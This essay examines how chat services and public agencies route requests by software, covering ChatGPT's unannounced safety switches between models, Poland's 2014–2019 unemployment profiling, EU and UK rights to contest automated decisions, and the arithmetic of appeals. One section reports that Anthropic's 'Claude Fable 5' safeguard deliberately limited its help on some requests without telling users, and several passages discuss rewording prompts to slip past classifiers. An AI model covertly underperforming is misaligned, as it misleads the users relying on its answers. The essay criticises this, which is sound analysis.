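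Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. He said each switch was temporary and applied to one message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

That puts the router at level 8 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, where the computer informs the human only if asked. Answering on request is a poor substitute for notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they think of asking. The reply could also be about the wrong message, because the router chooses a model for each message and the one that answers "Which model are you?" may not be the one that wrote the previous answer. If Lex was right about questions on the model's persona, asking might itself cause a switch. The label on the original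 answer avoids these problems.

Even a well-made router could draw the complaints about harmless messages. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and that the router catches 90% of those messages and correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. Out of a million messages, it moves 900 that show distress and 9,990 that don't, and it leaves 100 that show distress with the ordinary model. About eleven out of twelve switches are then over-triage, since they send the user to a more restrictive model than the message needs. Users write plenty of angry posts about these unnecessary switches but probably none about the 100 missed messages, because the users who sent those have no reason to think that the router should have moved them.

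On 3 October OpenAI changed which model received these conversations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so ChatGPT would send them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. The change may well have helped people by giving them a good answer sooner. But a month earlier, OpenAI had justified rerouting by citing the better record of reasoning models. That reason no longer applied, and anyone who trusted the rerouted answers because of it would have had to read the release notes to find out.

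### What OpenAI announces in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers in a help article, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, that the Instant setting would no longer move hard questions to a higher thinking level. It added that "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety." The article didn't mention any notice of that switch or any way to opt out. By late November, OpenAI had removed the sentence. The removal doesn't show that the switching had stopped, and people who read only the newer version wouldn't know it had ever happened.

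OpenAI is more open about other changes to a user's request. OpenAI shows a message when a cybersecurity or biology request needs extra safety checks, and offers a retry with a faster model. Its documents describe four kinds of change:

| Why ChatGPT switches or delays | What the user can find out | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A hard question in Instant, on a Business plan | A setting shows whether automatic thinking is on | Change the setting |
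| The user reaches a usage limit | When the limit resets, if that information is available | Wait or choose another model |
| A cybersecurity or biology request needs extra checks | A message explains the delay | Wait or retry with a faster model |
| A safety switch in a sensitive conversation | The active model, on request | Nothing described |

In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI explained that it also sent high-risk cybersecurity traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, and that it was still refining the notifications.

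Age can also affect which version of ChatGPT a person gets. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company gives people the under-18 version when it isn't confident about their age, but adults would be able to leave this restrictive version by verifying their age.

The September 2025 plan, the October note and the 2026 help article give no error rate for safety routing. OpenAI does test how its models respond to people who show signs of psychosis, mania or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Those tests measure how good the answer is once a message reaches a model, not how many distressed people the router misses or how many others it reroutes by mistake.

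An accurate label may not show how long a model works on a question. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced that time for GPT-5.2 Thinking in its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on 4 February. During those 25 days, neither the model's name nor the setting showed users that anything had changed. Some users also doubt that the labels are accurate. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, people claimed that the label named GPT-5.6 Sol when a smaller model had answered. The claim is unverified, and another participant asked how to reproduce it.

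### A hidden safeguard at Anthropic

Like its rival OpenAI, Anthropic reroutes flagged requests. For a few days in 2026 it went further, deliberately giving less useful answers to some requests without telling users. Claude Fable 5, released that June, had a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier systems. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that it would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests.

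Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, objects that the figure measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. That is correct, although the figure does mean that at most 3 requests in 10,000 could have been false positives. The rate could be much higher for the people most likely to trigger the safeguard. If 1 request in 1,000 concerned the development of language models, the safeguard could have affected up to 30% of those requests.

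Anthropic published the system card on 9 June and had apologised by 11 June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's promise that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the same change.

Claude now shows a notice when it switches models and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the kinds of request that can trigger a switch. Users can turn automatic switching off, and the conversation then pauses until they edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Turning it off moves the decision from level 7 on the scale, where the computer acts and then informs the user, to roughly level 5, where it waits for approval.

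The visible version still has faults. After a switch, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic writes that its false positive rates are lowest for biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but it gives no figures. In those categories it charges for requests that it blocks before any output, so a user can pay for a request that the classifier blocked by mistake.

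Despite their disputes, the two companies are alike in that both now tell users about checks for dangerous biology or cybersecurity. The ChatGPT switch that users found hard to see concerns people who may be distressed, and the arguments for not telling users about it are different.

### The case for silence

A company could defend hidden routing by arguing that telling users about it helps people evade the classifier, may hurt someone in distress, and interrupts the conversation.

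The first reason for hiding a safeguard is that anyone who can see when it acts can keep rewording a request until the safeguard no longer does. Anthropic gave this reason for its original safeguard. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner. The company kept this reasoning when it apologised. It ended its statement, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by warning that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time.

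Notifying users therefore has a downside, and part of it falls on people who have done nothing wrong. But each false positive is much less harmful when the user can see it. Suppose a researcher spends four hours looking for a fault in her own work after a hidden false positive, while a visible one takes her ten minutes of rewording. Researchers are better off with visible safeguards unless these produce more than 24 times as many false positives. This comparison leaves out the attackers who get through. In biology, the harm they could do could outweigh everything else, and Anthropic defends its broad biology classifiers on that ground.

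The evasion argument is much weaker for distress routing. Some people would reword a message to keep a model they like, and a few of them might be at serious risk. But ChatGPT names its model on request, so anyone determined to avoid the router can already check for switches, and leaving them unannounced mostly hides them from people who don't suspect anything.

A more serious objection to disclosing the routing is that it could hurt someone. A person who has just written about wanting to die might feel judged if a banner said that software had classified her as distressed, and she might stop writing. That is a good argument against the banner, but a weaker one against a small label with the model's name, which needn't mention distress.

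Not telling a user that she has been switched to another model could also hurt her. The Decoder describes users who had formed emotional attachments to ChatGPT and found GPT-5 cold when it replaced the older model. To such a user, an unexplained change of tone in the middle of a painful conversation could feel like a rejection. OpenAI could compare the harms of labeling the switch and hiding it by showing the label to a randomly chosen group of users, but its announcements of the router mention no such test.

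A pop-up for every switch would annoy users. In the example of a million messages, ChatGPT would show 10,890 pop-ups, about eleven in twelve of them to people who weren't in distress, and users would soon learn to dismiss them without reading. A label beside the answer avoids the interruption. Claude has one, and in August 2025 ChatGPT showed one to users who hovered over a particular button.

A company can't report every technical decision behind an answer, such as which data centre handled it, but it could report any switch that replaces something the user chose or could noticeably change the answer. Users who selected GPT-4o but got another model had a stronger claim to know than users who select Auto, who have asked the service to choose for them.

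### Telling users that a switch happened and telling them why

People debating whether to tell users about a switch between models often conflate which model answered, what kind of content triggered the switch, and which exact words or score were responsible.

A user needs only the model's name to adjust how much she trusts an answer. The name also helps an attacker somewhat, because he can see whether his latest wording worked, but he can't tell from it which part to change.

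Knowing what kind of content triggered the rerouting helps a user judge whether the classifier made a mistake. If a baker asks why his sourdough won't rise and learns that a biology safeguard rerouted his question, he can be fairly sure it was a false positive. He can also make a specific complaint, whether or not the law entitles him to an explanation.

Knowing the exact trigger would help an honest user even more, especially if it was in a file she had forgotten about. It would also be the most useful detail to an attacker, who could remove the offending words and try again. A service therefore has a reasonable case for withholding the trigger where misuse could be catastrophic, but that reason doesn't justify hiding the switch.

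In a conversation about distress, a service could show the model's name beside the answer and explain in its help pages that emotional conversations may go to a different model. The reply could then offer support without telling the user how the software had classified her. She could find out why the model changed if she wanted to, but wouldn't have to read about it while she was distressed.

### Developers' rules for their assistants

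OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document of rules for how its models should behave. According to the release notes, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI announced a further update on 29 October.

Earlier updates dealt with people at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how a model can acknowledge someone's feelings without agreeing with false beliefs. That December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When there is a credible risk, the model should encourage them to involve a parent, another trusted adult or a professional, and make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving people in distress crisis resources and connecting them with someone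 they trust.

These rules apply to what a model writes, but the router acts before the model writes anything. An answer can accurately describe the model's limits without mentioning that the user had chosen a different model, and the model may have no record of that choice. A promise of clear answers therefore doesn't ensure that users can see the routing. That would take a rule for the whole product, such as labeling every answer with the name of the model that wrote it and telling users when a switch has removed help they asked for.

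Someone in danger needs a crisis line's number far more than the name of the model. ChatGPT Health's unreliable crisis banner showed that services can't assume the number will appear just because they designed it to.

### What a user can do

To find out which model wrote an answer, a user should look for a label on it before asking the chatbot. In Claude, she can also turn off automatic switching, which is worthwhile if a weaker answer would do more harm than a pause.

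If an important answer isn't labelled with the model that wrote it, a user can select the model she wants and ask again in a new conversation. It may help to ask factual and emotional questions separately, because a router could send the whole message to a stricter model if, for example, she asks about tax while describing her divorce. She shouldn't leave out symptoms or thoughts of harming herself to keep a model she prefers, because those facts are the most likely to change what she needs. If the two answers differ, she has good reason to check both against another source, though the difference doesn't prove that the model was switched, since the same model can answer the same question differently.

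If the user can't find out where her message was routed, she can still consider whether the service tends to reroute messages like hers. In the two-model example, an unlabelled answer has an 86% chance of being right on average. If the router moves mostly emotional messages and hers was emotional, she should assume the chance is closer to 70%. She doesn't need to investigate further if she would act on the answer even at 70%.

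A caller who can't see how she has been routed can ask what priority her case has, what would change it, and when she should expect to hear from someone. Even if nobody will tell her the priority, she can use the expected time to decide when to call again. Without one, she can't tell whether the service is about to call her or has moved her to the bottom of the list. If she might be having a medical emergency, or is thinking about suicide, she should call the emergency number or a crisis line without waiting to find out how any software has routed her.

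## Contesting a route

A patient who learns that software has labelled her request "not urgent" may want the service to change the label. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to have a routing decision about them reviewed and changed. Many services offer something similar, such as an explanation, a way to avoid the software, or a promise that staff check its decisions.

The woman with a slight fever who is on an immune-suppressing drug can contest her route only if she can start a human review herself, add the fact that the software missed the drug, and get a different route if that fact warrants one. An explanation might list the facts the software used, which would let her see that it had missed the drug, but it would not change her route. Opting out would let her phone the practice instead, perhaps after a longer wait, but nobody would look at what the software got wrong. A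 human review could change the route, but the service usually chooses which cases staff review, and she may never get to mention the drug.

To appeal, a person first has to know that they have been given a route and what it is. They also need reasons, though a list of the facts the software used may be enough for them to spot what is missing. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change the software's output. The reviewer also needs information the software lacked, since a nurse who sees only the score has little reason to change it. Finally, the answer has to come in time. If a wrong route keeps a customer in a queue for three days, an appeal that takes four days doesn't help them.

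### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The scheme met almost none of these requirements.

A clerk interviewed each person using an electronic questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the registration record, including age, sex and education, and the clerk chose the other sixteen from fixed lists. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the example of a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. Although the question sounded open-ended, the clerk had to match the reply to one of 22 options.

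Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software totalled the points under two headings, the person's distance from the labour market and their readiness to enter it. It then multiplied the totals by set weights, compared the result with fixed limits, and recommended a profile. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from a Berlin institute for internet research, gives the share of people in each:

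| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
| II | 65% | The full range, including training and subsidised work, if funds were available |
| III | 33% | No regular programmes, only special ones that job centres rarely offered |

About 1.07 million people were registered as unemployed in late 2017, so profile III would have covered roughly 350,000 of them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes this group as formally excluded from most programmes because the system classed them as lacking "employment potential". In return, they no longer had to look for work.

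Some of the fixed answers were unfair to the people they described. A woman who registered to find a job and get the free public health insurance that came with registration could give only one main reason, and choosing the insurance counted against her. When people were asked what they would do to improve their chances of finding work, one answer that counted in their favour was working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

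### What people knew about their profile

*Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (Kuba and Staszewska, 2022) explains that job centres had to tell people what help their profile allowed, but didn't have to explain how their answers had led to it. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret because it thought people would tailor their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, requested the details under freedom of information law and published them after winning in court. According to AlgorithmWatch, this helped people understand the system and helped some of them game it.

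The ministry's case for secrecy was reasonable for questions on motivation, because clerks couldn't check the answers. But keeping the scoring of recorded facts secret protected very little, since a claimant can't change her age by finding out how many points it scores. A question that stops working once people know how it is scored is also a poor way to decide who gets training.

### Whether anyone could appeal

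A man in profile III who wanted a training course had no separate right of appeal against his profile. Poland's Ombudsman challenged this before the Constitutional Tribunal. According to the judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Ombudsman accepted that people could complain under general administrative law, but considered this inadequate. Job centres didn't have to give reasons for a profile, so a court would have had nothing to check, and the employment law set no deadline for dealing with complaints.

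The minister replied that people could ask for a new profile at any time. He also argued that an appeal wouldn't work because nobody recorded the interviews, so the appeal body would in effect have to profile the person again. It would, but this is a weak objection because a second interview with a different clerk would take about as long as the first and would let the person add whatever the first had left out.

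The Tribunal ruled unanimously that the constitution didn't require a separate appeal (Constitutional Tribunal, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). On the same day, it notified lawmakers of other faults in the scheme (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt S 3/18*, 2018). One fault, which undermined the minister's reply, was that the regulations didn't make clear whether an unemployed person could ask for a new profile or only the job centre could start the process, so centres might treat people differently.

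If someone refused profiling, the job centre had to remove them from the unemployment register. The Tribunal objected to such a severe penalty in a procedure that told people so little. The speaker of the lower house of parliament pointed out that people who refused could still register as jobseekers and get some help, and that anyone removed from the register could appeal. He said the appeal would have to examine how the profiling had been done. Someone who lost their registration for refusing a profile therefore had a clearer right of appeal than someone who accepted an incorrect profile.

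### Clerks who rarely changed the result

Clerks had the final say over each profile and could have corrected mistakes that people couldn't appeal against. According to early figures reported by AlgorithmWatch, clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results, and later research put the share below 4%. They had to give detailed reasons for changing a profile but none for accepting it. They also had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

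Automation bias may have contributed too, but training clerks to resist it would not have removed these obstacles. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same scheme, identifies four kinds of influence on how clerks oversaw the software: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology.

The override figures understate the clerks' influence, because some clerks chose questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted, and this didn't count as an override. The practice could help a person with a sympathetic clerk, but somebody with a stricter clerk had no way to ask for the same treatment.

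### How the scheme ended

Individuals had little chance of changing their own profiles, but public bodies ended the scheme. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

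The Tribunal then removed the scheme's legal basis. It struck down the provision that let the minister decide by regulation how to set profiles, because the constitution requires parliament to regulate the collection of personal data by statute. The provision was to lapse after 12 months. In a memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the government gave the ruling as its reason for changing the law, and parliament repealed profiling in April 2019.

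Kuba and Staszewska point out that the ruling against the scheme rested on formal grounds, so a future government could bring profiling back. The ruling also came too late for many people. Someone wrongly put in profile III in 2014 could have waited five years for the rules to change, and nobody gained a right to have an old profile reconsidered.

### Automated decisions under EU and UK law

The Tribunal's notice cited Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Even then, people need safeguards, which usually include the right to human intervention, to give their view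 and to contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data.

Services could try to avoid the word "solely" by having a clerk approve every result, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied a score predicting whether the applicant would repay. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a job centre that changed fewer than 4% of profiles might struggle to show that its clerks were making the decisions. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that they weren't, because they may have reached the same answers independently. The ruling's application is also less clear when the same organisation produces the score and makes the final decision.

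*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what people can find out about such decisions. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. This would be very useful in triage. If the woman with the fever asks what difference her drug would have made and is told "none", she knows that the software ignores it.

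In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules. Organisations can now make many significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use health data, as most medical triage does. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so these rules may still apply when a receptionist clicks "accept" 300 times a day.

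These rights are often too slow for triage. Organisations in the EU normally have a month to answer a request under the GDPR, and can extend this in complex cases. UK organisations have 30 days just to acknowledge a data protection complaint. That may be fast enough to correct a job centre profile that lasts for months, but not a wrong ambulance priority.

### The AI Act and the right to a human agent

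The EU's AI Act lists several kinds of triage software as high-risk, including systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients. Organisations that use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about people will have to tell those people that it is being used. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will also be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules also apply when a human makes the final decision.

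These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency-call triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before those dates.

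The AI Act has two other gaps for people who want to contest a route. It gives them a right to an explanation but no right to have the route changed. It also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people. The Polish questionnaire might therefore have fallen outside the Act despite its effect on people's lives, although the GDPR would still have applied to their data.

Some consumer laws give customers access to a human agent. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask to speak to a person when a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 requires large companies and providers of basic services to offer service from a person, and gives them a year to adapt. They will have to answer 95% of requests to speak to a person within three minutes on average.

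A customer with a missing refund could use the Spanish law to get past a chatbot and reach a person, but that doesn't guarantee a different route. If the agent can only read out the software's answer, the customer still can't contest it.

### An ambulance, a refund and a chat model

Most of the stronger rights depend on whether a route has a legal or similarly significant effect. In 2018 guidance, EU data protection regulators considered whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, has a lasting impact, or excludes them from something. They gave access to health services as an example.

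A low ambulance priority can easily meet this test. If a man having a heart attack waits 40 minutes instead of eight, the delay could kill him. It is harder to establish that software alone made the decision. Dispatchers in Copenhagen disregarded some correct cardiac-arrest alerts, so a court would probably conclude that the dispatchers made the decision. From December 2027 the AI Act should cover such a call whether the software or a dispatcher decided, but an explanation won't bring the ambulance sooner. The caller should ring again and describe what has changed.

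A slow refund queue would probably fail the test. A three-day wait for a reply about £40 is annoying, but it doesn't determine whether the customer gets his money. He would have a better case if the software closed his claim. The dispute over a €10 phone contract suggests that the sum doesn't have to be large. His case would also be stronger if he needed the £40 for rent, though the company may have no way of knowing that.

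Most switches between chat models would fail too. A baker whose question about sourdough goes to a weaker model loses very little. A switch could matter much more to someone in distress, but she would struggle to show that the original model would have answered better. An adult whom the software misclassifies as a teenager may have a stronger claim, because he stays on the restricted version until he proves his age.

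People therefore have the weakest legal rights over some of the routes that are hardest to see. Services can still choose to let users contest these routes, and small matters don't need a formal appeal. For most chat users, a button that sends the message to the model they originally chose would be enough.

### Why a good appeals process can look bad

A service that accepts appeals will probably count how many succeed, and it can easily misread the figure. In the example of 1,000 contacts, the classifier labels 786 people "not urgent", and 2 of them have an emergency. Suppose 1 of those 2 people appeals, along with 5% of the 784 people without an emergency, or about 39. If the reviewer judges every case correctly, 1 appeal in 40 succeeds.

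Only one of the 40 appeals succeeds, but it halves the number of missed emergencies. If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a needless escalation, as the service's threshold implies, the appeals are worthwhile as long as each review is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless escalation. A short phone call would normally be well below that limit.

One in 40 people who appeal has an emergency, compared with 1 in 393 of everyone labelled "not urgent".

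Making the process harder to use can raise the success rate while leaving more sick people at home:

| Appeals process | Appeals from people with an emergency | Appeals from others | Success rate | Missed emergencies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form, few people finish it | 0.2 | 4 | 1 in 21 | 1.8 |
| As in the example | 1 | 39 | 1 in 40 | 1 |
| One tap in the app | 2 | 157 | 1 in 79 | 0 |

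In the first row, the assumed appeal rates are 10% for people with a missed emergency and 0.5% for everyone else. In the last row, they are 100% and 20%. Appeals made through the long form succeed nearly four times as often as those made through the one-tap process, but the long form leaves nearly all the missed emergencies uncorrected. The one-tap process catches both emergencies but requires 119 more reviews than in the example.

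The success rate also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the scores might reject all 40 appeals, and the service could then report that its reviews had found no errors. The rate would be 100% if the reviewer granted every appeal. A service that receives no appeals can't assume that its routes are right either, since people may not know that they can appeal a route or even that they have been assigned one.

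### Persistence and delay

A serious objection to appeals is that they help people who are good at complaining. Suppose one of the two people with a missed emergency is a confident speaker with a 90% chance of appealing, and the other barely speaks the language and has a 10% chance. On average half still appeal, as in the example, but nearly all the benefit goes to the confident speaker.

Appeals can also delay other patients. On a day when the classifier flags 214 people and clinicians can make only 150 calls, they reach about 13 of the 18 emergencies on the list. If they first spend 40 of those calls on appeals, they find one missed emergency but reach about three fewer on the main list. If each review takes a quarter as long as an ordinary call, the 40 reviews take as long as 10 calls, in which clinicians would have found about 0.84 emergencies, slightly fewer than the one they find through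 appeals.

These figures support short reviews rather than a ban on appeals. A reviewer can begin by asking what the software didn't know, and end the call quickly if the person has nothing to add. The service could also require a new fact for a second appeal, which would stop people from getting a better route just by asking repeatedly. Worsening symptoms should count as a new fact.

### Fast re-triage and random audits

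*Re-triage* means assessing a request again with new or corrected information. It can be much faster than an appeal because nobody has to decide whether the first route was wrong. A patient who corrects the medication entry in her request, for example, could get a new route within seconds. If the classifier can't use the correction, the service should send the request to a nurse.

Sometimes a service can get the same benefit without waiting for anyone to appeal. In the earlier example, asking everyone labelled "not urgent" whether they take an immune-suppressing drug would identify the 40 or so who do, including one with an emergency. The appeals also found one emergency, but asking everyone would work just as well for people who never complain, provided they understand the question.

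Restrictive routes need a different safeguard, because they can do harm while people wait for an answer. If a welfare office keeps paying a claimant until it has reviewed her case, a mistaken investigation won't leave her unable to pay rent. The office risks paying people who turn out not to qualify, so continuing payments makes most sense when investigations clear most people or the office can recover the money without causing hardship.

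Random audits can find mistakes that nobody reports. Suppose the service phones 50 randomly chosen people labelled "not urgent" each day for 40 days. At a rate of 1 missed emergency in 393 people, it should find about five in 2,000 calls. The calls would take 100 to 167 hours at three to five minutes each. Finding five would still give only a rough estimate, since it would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 170.

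Calling only people who scored close to the threshold would find more emergencies per hour, but it would miss any that the classifier had scored very low, such as when a patient's crucial symptom wasn't on the form. A service could therefore make most of its calls to people near the threshold and choose the rest at random from everyone else. If it calls on the same day, it can still help the people it finds.

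Audits can also reveal patterns that no individual could see. A single mother placed in profile III knew only her own result, but the Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers were more likely to be placed there. An audit published a year later doesn't get her onto a training course this month, though, so she still needs a quick way to have her profile changed.
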